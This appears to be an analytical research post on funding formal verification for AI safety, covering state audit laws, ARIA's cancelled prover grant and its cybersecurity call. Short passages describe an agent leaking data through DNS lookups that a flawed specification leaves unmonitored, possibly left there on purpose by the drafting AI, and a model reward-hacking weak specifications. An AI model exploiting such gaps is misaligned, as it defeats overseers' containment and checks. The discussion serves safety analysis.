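Some of the demand for assurance now comes from legislation. In early July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. California and New York already had safety and transparency laws for large AI developers, but Illinois goes further by requiring developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement follows a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

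Illinois requires large developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of using models internally. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarizes these duties and the rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, and doesn't mention mathematical proof. Before the signing, the law firm Akerman explained that the audits would determine whether developers follow their own stated protocols.

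A proof matters to an Illinois audit mainly if the developer, in its own protocols, promises something that a proof could establish. If a developer wrote "our agents can reach the internet only through the monitored channel", it could show the auditor a checked proof, although test results and network logs might also be enough. A a promise such as "we take reasonable steps to contain our agents" is too vague to prove. It is also harder to break, which gives developers a reason to avoid the exact statements that formal verification needs.

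California followed on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 is Chapter 179 of that year's statutes (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). According to CIO Dive, it establishes how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

An analysis by the California State Assembly, written before SB 813 passed, defines two kinds of audit. One checks whether an AI system complies with state law, and the other assesses it against an "advanced safety standard". Neither definition mentions formal evidence or rules it out. Proofs could play a role in the second kind if whoever writes the standard requires them, for instance a checked proof that an agent's sandbox has no unmonitored exit. Drafting such a requirement, with a public specification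 and a worked example, would cost a safety funder far less than building a prover, and could create paying customers for existing provers.

Government purchasing could do the same without a new audit law. The Tech Policy Press opinion piece *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* calls federal purchasing the fastest lever available and suggests that US agencies pilot buying verified systems in a handful of programmes. This is only a proposal, but a buyer as large as the federal government could make a supplier produce evidence that no private customer had asked for.

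### What still slows adoption

Customers who want formal evidence have to find people who can produce it and people who can judge it. Slides from HCSS (2026), a conference on high-confidence software, list four reasons why formal methods have been slow to spread:

- **Integration:** verification needs specialised tools, and the experts who use them have to coordinate closely with the developers.
- **Workforce:** both government and industry lack people with the necessary skills.
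- **Perception:** potential users wrongly believe that the costs and delays are always prohibitive.
- **Policy:** no clear guidance recognises formal methods or rewards their use.

Proofs at a dollar each should correct the misconception about cost, and AI agents can take over some of the specialists' work, but neither does much about policy. Audits may even worsen the shortage of specialists at first, because auditors have to understand what a proof assumes before they accept it, and few people who can read a Lean specification work for audit firms.

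The infrastructure that AI runs on is a promising place to start. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) presents for public discussion a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes further and describes a design for data centres meant to protect trained models against the most capable state attackers. The design uses strictly separated parts, one-way data links, and formally verified protocols between the parts.

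A laboratory has a commercial reason to want such a building, because a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and a thief could copy it in minutes. Some of the same walls would also help contain an AI system that tried to get out. But the laboratory can benefit from the building without showing anyone else that it works, so outsiders will get that evidence only if an insurer, a customer or a law requires it.

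## ARIA's decision to stop funding its own AI provers

In 2025, the UK's ARIA cancelled an £18 million grant for specialised AI provers, partly because it expected general-purpose AI to do much the same job soon. It kept the money in formal methods and spent it on other parts of the problem.

### The plan of 2024

ARIA designed the original programme around gatekeepers, which let an AI system's decision take effect only after checking a proof that the decision meets a safety specification. ARIA wanted to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries while using gatekeepers. It hoped this would help build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through them.

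The programme had three technical areas. The first, scaffolding, covered the language and software for writing world models, specifications and proof certificates. The second, machine learning, covered AI that worked well with that scaffolding. The third, applications, covered trying the result on energy networks, clinical trials and similar systems.

ARIA planned to give the whole machine learning area to one organisation. In its first call, ARIA (2025) offered to fund up to five teams of one or two people to spend 3.5 months writing a full proposal. It then invited anyone, including teams it had not funded, to compete for an £18 million grant running from early 2026 to the end of 2027. The winner had to be a non-profit with strong governance and security, because ARIA thought the capabilities it was funding could do harm if their developers managed the risks badly.

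Dougherty described the planned organisation as somewhat like a frontier laboratory specialising in ARIA's new language, so the grant would presumably have funded AI that helped people write specifications and world models as well as searching for proofs.

### The cancellation and what followed

Applications were due on 1 October 2025, and ARIA stopped the selection at about that time. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained the decision in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). He had come to think he would probably select no team, because he expected many of the capabilities "to come online soon by default". He hadn't realised he could call off the selection so late until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it.

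The £18 million went to tooling, the new name for scaffolding. The tools had been meant mainly for controlling physical systems, but ARIA widened their scope to include verifying software and hardware and auditing groups of AI agents. In 2026, ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of physical applications and focused on cybersecurity instead. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann succeeded him as director. The new thesis (Ammann, 2026) came out on 20 May, the same day as a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects.

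The sums ARIA has announced for the largest parts of the programme are:

| Part | Announced sum | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of world models | Up to £3.5 million for a year, then an estimated £1.9 million | Some of the 22 projects have closed |
| Software and interfaces | £14.2 million | Work continues |
| Machine learning | £18 million | ARIA cancelled it and moved the money to tooling |
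| Cybersecurity | £20 million | ARIA chose eight projects and kept the call open |

The figure for software and interfaces comes from *ARIA*, a funding notice from Innovate UK Business Connect. These sums total £57.6 million of the programme's £59 million, without counting the first physical applications or the social science projects. Some of the sums probably overlap, or ARIA won't spend all of them in full.

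In its cybersecurity call, ARIA sought three to six "blue teams" to build verified software, at £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one "red team" to attack it. By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight projects, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Seven blue teams and a red team would cost at least £19.5 million at the planned rates, and ARIA was still inviting proposals, so it has probably made some smaller awards or found more money.

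A later notice, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, lists a further round that closed on 31 October, with decisions due by 30 November. ARIA expects to fund only a few more projects this way and may fund none in a given round.

### Which reasons concern redundancy

Dalrymple's main reason was the speed of general AI progress. He said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, had also exceeded his expectations. He did not mention Harmonic, Axiom or any other company that specialises in proofs, so the decision is poor evidence that venture capital has made safety funding redundant. ARIA's reasoning does not depend on those companies staying open, but it does depend on the large laboratories continuing to sell access to their best models.

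The grant's value depends on how much sooner the funded team would finish its prover than a company would start selling a similar one. Suppose the team needed until January 2027 to hire people and train a model. If ARIA expected the commercial prover in January 2029, the grant would make a prover available two years earlier. If ARIA expected it in the middle of 2026, the grant would gain no time, even though the proofs would be just as important.

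The forecast looks accurate so far. In May 2026, ARIA cited a benchmark on which off-the-shelf models had produced verified programs for only 27% of the Lean tasks. Before the end of that year, commercial models had perfect scores on several related benchmarks. The planned organisation would have been less than a year old by then, and would probably have been training a model that was already out of date.

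But those benchmarks mostly use Lean, which has a large public library for models to learn from. Hardly anyone has written anything in ARIA's new language, so general-purpose models will have to learn it from documentation and a few examples. They may not learn it as well as a model trained for the purpose. The near-perfect scores on VeriSoftBench are encouraging because its theorems depend on definitions that each project wrote for itself, but those projects were also in Lean.

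The grant would also have created a non-profit, outside the large laboratories, that could build and run its own prover. Commercial progress doesn't replace that, because teams that rent their provers depend on the companies that sell them, unless open-weight models are good enough for their work.

Another reason was that ARIA thinks countries are now less likely to agree on a gatekeeper system in time. It also says that AI progress has disproved an earlier hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. If anyone can use a powerful model directly, a gatekeeper protects only the people who choose to use one. These changes make gatekeeper demonstrations less valuable, and would do so even if no company had ever funded formal methods.

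ARIA also now expects AI to change society sooner than it previously thought, so it wants results sooner. A team can find out within weeks whether attackers can break a piece of software, whereas a drug company may need a year to learn whether a supply-chain controller works. This reason, too, would apply even if the field were completely neglected.

So only the speed of AI progress supports the redundancy argument, and only for provers. ARIA kept the £18 million in formal methods, which suggests that it didn't think the rest of that field was redundant. This is fairly weak evidence, because ARIA was choosing how to spend money within a programme it had already launched, and a funder starting from nothing might have chosen another field.

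ARIA's move to cybersecurity looks like the wrong choice if neglectedness is the only criterion. HASH's customers in the drug industry were not yet ready to pay for verified controllers, and ARIA cancelled the next round of that work. It put £20 million into secure software, which already had paying customers and investors. Urgency may justify the move, but ARIA then has to choose components that those customers and investors would not fund.

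### Whether the progress should have been a surprise

Dougherty thought it was roughly true that general-purpose models would become good at ARIA's language as a side effect of their other training, but he was puzzled that ARIA had not allowed for this when it drew up the plan. Dalrymple seemed to Dougherty to believe so strongly in scaling (making models better by using more computing power and data) that new capabilities alone would not have surprised him into changing course.

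He also speculated that ARIA was put off by the difficulty of aligning the incentives of a new organisation that suddenly receives millions of pounds. But he would have expected the original plan to allow for that too, and ARIA hasn't given this as a reason.

Dalrymple answers that four or five models in a row beat his expectations, which is a better reason to change a forecast than one impressive release. Still, Dougherty has a point, because the possibility that general models would overtake a specialised one was already fairly well known in 2024, and a plan that depended on this not happening before the end of 2027 was risky.

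ARIA lost little from the mistake. In the proposal phase, five teams of two people worked for 3.5 months, which comes to at most about three years of one person's work. ARIA stopped before it had committed the £18 million. Its software grants have a similar safeguard, a decision after 12 months on whether to continue. Applicants also lost some of their work, and Dougherty knew of at least one venture that had formed with this grant in mind.

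### Whether AI will supply the other parts too

ARIA's reasoning also seems to apply to the work it still funds. General-purpose models became good at proofs largely because they were getting better at almost everything. Writing specifications and world models requires reading documents, asking people questions and writing code, and general-purpose models are getting better at all three. If a model will be able to write a good specification for a few dollars in 2028, there may be little reason to pay a person to write one now.

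The usual reply is that a prover can learn from a proof checker, which checks whether each attempt succeeded. Nothing similar checks whether a specification matches what people want. In *AI for software engineering*, Meyer (2025) identifies the difficulty of specifying goals as one of the two main obstacles to AI programming. He notes that writing a prompt is a form of requirements engineering, which he considers one of the toughest disciplines in software engineering.

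A laboratory could train a model on cases that people have already judged, but this catches rare mistakes poorly. Suppose a specification gives the wrong verdict on one case in 1,000, and the laboratory tests it on 234 random cases, the average number per problem in Verus-SpecGym. The specification passes all of them with probability

0.999²³⁴ ≈ 0.79.

The model then usually gets the same reward as it would for a perfect specification. Cutting the probability of this to 5% would take about 3,000 cases. Cases designed to break a specification work better than random ones, but they require human work.

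This reply has become weaker, because AI already drafts specifications and helps test them. The best agent in Verus-SpecGym wrote specifications that passed for more than three-quarters of the problems. Cheap provers help too. If S(x, y) means that the specification accepts output y for input x, a prover can try to prove that

for every x there is exactly one y such that S(x, y).

The specification that only requires a sorted output would fail this test, because for the input [3, 1, 2] it allows both [1, 2, 3] and an empty list. The prover could show the user both outputs, and the user would see at once which is wrong. Many good specifications allow more than one output, so failing the test doesn't always mean the specification is wrong. But a prover can also check whether a system that does nothing would satisfy the specification, which would expose the water tank whose valve never opens.

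World models have a further advantage, because a laboratory can check some of their predictions against real data without asking anyone what they want. For example, it can train a model to predict inflow and score it on rainfall records that were not used in training. This works well for ordinary weather but much less well for a storm unlike any in the records.

AI will therefore probably do most of the drafting without any help from safety funders. In the earlier example with invented costs, a specification cost 15 units. If 9 of these were for drafting and 6 for finding out what people want and checking the result with them, AI that cut the drafting cost by 95% would reduce the total to about 6.5 units, nearly all of it for people's time. A grant would then achieve little if it paid an engineer to write formulas, but would still be useful if it paid for the tank's owner and the neighbour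 to agree on a rule.

Somebody also has to ask for the specification. A model may be able to write a rule that protects the neighbour's cellar, but the owner didn't order that rule even though an engineer could have written it in an afternoon. Making the rule cheaper to write removes only part of the owner's reason for not ordering it.

It also matters whether people can trust the AI that drafts the specifications. ARIA writes that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". That is true of proofs, which a proof checker has to accept, but not of specifications. Suppose a laboratory wants to prove that an agent can send messages only through a monitored channel, and an AI drafts the definition of "message". If the definition leaves out DNS lookups of internet addresses, the agent can leak data by looking up made-up addresses that encode it. The proof checker would accept the proof whether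 the AI left the gap by mistake or on purpose.

ARIA says it doesn't know how far it can rely on AI for this work. In its thesis, it assumes that AI agents can speed up formal methods without being trusted blindly, but how much they help depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. ARIA's open questions include whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. It is therefore funding ways for people to write and audit specifications together with AI. The auditing tools will matter more if AI is less trustworthy than ARIA hopes.

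### Publishing tasks for laboratories to train on

ARIA no longer needs to build a prover, but it can still influence what commercial provers are good at. It plans to release its tools as open source, with examples such as a verified firewall, because it believes frontier companies are eager for new and difficult training tasks. The tools will become more useful if the next models get better at using them.

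Dalrymple adds that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than ordinary tests. A model that has to pass ten tests can write a program that handles only those ten inputs, while a proof has to cover every input. But a model can still exploit a weak specification. If a training task asks for a verified sorting program but requires only that the output be in order, the model can earn the reward with a program that always returns an empty list. Thousands of such tasks would train it to look for gaps in specifications. A safety funder that pays for training tasks should probably spend most of that money on getting the specifications right.

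Before publishing anything, the funder should find out which skills are improving anyway. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* sets out a plan to benchmark AI on verification, use AI to improve the tools, and then protect critical systems with them. The benchmarks are meant to show which kinds of work improve through scale alone and which need new software around the model or new training signals. Galois sells formal methods and has an interest in their wider use, but these measurements would help even a funder that wanted to leave the field. ARIA had to rely on general measures of AI progress when it cancelled the machine learning grant.

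A funder could test additionality by preparing two similar sets of theorems, publishing one and keeping the other secret. Suppose current models prove 30% of each set. A year later, new models prove 80% of the published theorems, which are about noisy sensors, and 70% of the secret ones, which are about random failures. The funder can then take credit for about

(80 − 30) − (70 − 30) = 10 percentage points,

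and the other 40 would have come anyway. The true effect could be larger, because practice on sensors may also help with failures. It could also be smaller if models simply memorised the published proofs, so the funder should hold back some sensor theorems as well.

### Commissioning verified components

A funder can also choose something worth verifying and pay a team to verify it, as the cybersecurity call does. One of its example targets is a control plane for WireGuard, software that connects computers through encrypted tunnels. A company that uses WireGuard needs this separate program to decide which devices may connect to which machines. Tailscale and Cloudflare run widely used control planes, but ARIA says that neither has been formally verified.

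Let E be the set of enrolled devices and C(d) the set of machines that device d has instructions to reach. The main requirement is roughly that

machine m is in C(d) only if d is in E and the company's policy lets d reach m.

The proof shows that this requirement holds when the network starts, and that it still holds after any operation that enrols a device, changes a policy, replaces a key or revokes access. If somebody steals a laptop and the company revokes its access, a faulty program might remove the laptop from E but leave its connections in place. That would violate the requirement, so the proof would fail and the team would find the bug. The proof assumes that the tunnels work and that whoever issues identities does so correctly. If the help desk enrols the thief's own computer by mistake, the thief gets into the network even though the theorem is still true.

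ARIA's teams work in eight-week cycles. A blue team builds and verifies for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and the blue team spends the last week on the results and its next target. The red team provides some evidence that a proof checker can't, because a successful attack on a verified program reveals a gap in the specification, the threat model or the unverified code underneath. But one week is a short time, especially for a red team that has to attack several systems at once.

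The period from September 2026 to November 2027 has room for about eight cycles, or perhaps seven after breaks. ARIA expects each team to budget up to £200,000 per cycle for computing, so computing for seven cycles would cost up to £1.4 million, or about half of a typical award. Much of that will presumably go on renting commercial models, so ARIA will still pay to use AI provers that companies have built.

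The call requires teams to publish all specifications and proofs, though they keep ownership of the software. This fits the earlier diagnosis well, since a published specification is the part that a company can least easily charge for. Teams must also choose targets for which they can state a meaningful security specification. That is sensible for a 15-month project, but it leaves out vague harms to the public, which nobody yet knows how to specify.

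ARIA justifies the call by estimating that a robust defence against purely technical cyberattacks would be worth at least £1 trillion a year worldwide. The figure depends on old estimates of losses and a rough projection, and it doesn't show that the grants would fund work that wouldn't happen otherwise. Companies suffer many of these losses themselves, which gives them a reason to pay for the defence. But Kleppmann noted in December 2025 that industrial engineers seldom used formal methods, even for medical devices and aircraft. If proofs become cheaper, engineers may use these methods more often without grants.

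The best candidates are therefore components whose failure mostly hurts people other than the buyer. Containing AI agents looks better by that standard than protecting Android phones, since Google and the phone makers could lose customers if their phones were insecure. Agent security also attracts some commercial interest. In *The Great Security Update*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kathleen Fisher, who now heads ARIA, and Byron Cook of AWS discuss formal verification for critical infrastructure and for guardrails on future agents. AWS would benefit more from guardrails that protect its customers than from those that protect strangers.

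ARIA could roughly estimate how much of the work it funds wouldn't exist without it by tracking the proposals it narrowly rejects. If private funders had paid for four of ten rejected components a year later, with comparable proofs, that would suggest that about 60% of the components ARIA funded wouldn't exist without it. The real share may be lower, because the winning proposals were stronger and would have attracted investors more easily. A similar test for government purchasing, which Tech Policy Press recommended for verified systems, would be whether suppliers offered the same evidence to private buyers before the contract.

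### Paying people to write specifications

Late in 2025, Dougherty wrote that somebody should fund an organisation to work on eliciting and validating specifications, and asked whether anyone was doing so. The Secure Program Synthesis fellowship, which advertised for such work in May 2026, could add to the small number of people who can do it.

Fellows might go on to write specifications for banks and chip makers, which pay well. The field would gain, but it might not produce any more specifications that protect the public. A funder could reduce this risk by paying for particular results, such as a published limit on how many requests an agent may send to outside websites and a set of edge cases to test that limit.

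To measure what the fellowship adds, the organisers could follow both the fellows and the applicants they nearly accepted. If 10 of 20 fellows were still writing specifications for the public's benefit two years later, compared with 8 of 20 near misses, the fellowship would have added about two people. With numbers this small, one year's results would be weak evidence, but several years' results would be stronger. The organisers should also check whether anyone outside the fellowship has used the specifications, because they don't protect anyone until a company or auditor adopts them.

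### Spending the money elsewhere

A funder who accepts the whole redundancy argument would stop funding formal methods. It could instead support the Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, which funds research on making advanced AI systems act as intended. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that the project has £27 million for about 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. At that average, ARIA's £18 million would have funded another 40 projects. ARIA is one of the Alignment Project's supporters, so it can fund both fields.

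Companies fund alignment research too. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and AWS all support the Alignment Project, and the AI laboratories also do alignment research themselves. A funder choosing between alignment research and specification projects would have to look at the best proposals that the Alignment Project turned down, find out whether the applicants did the work anyway, and compare those proposals with the best unfunded specification projects.
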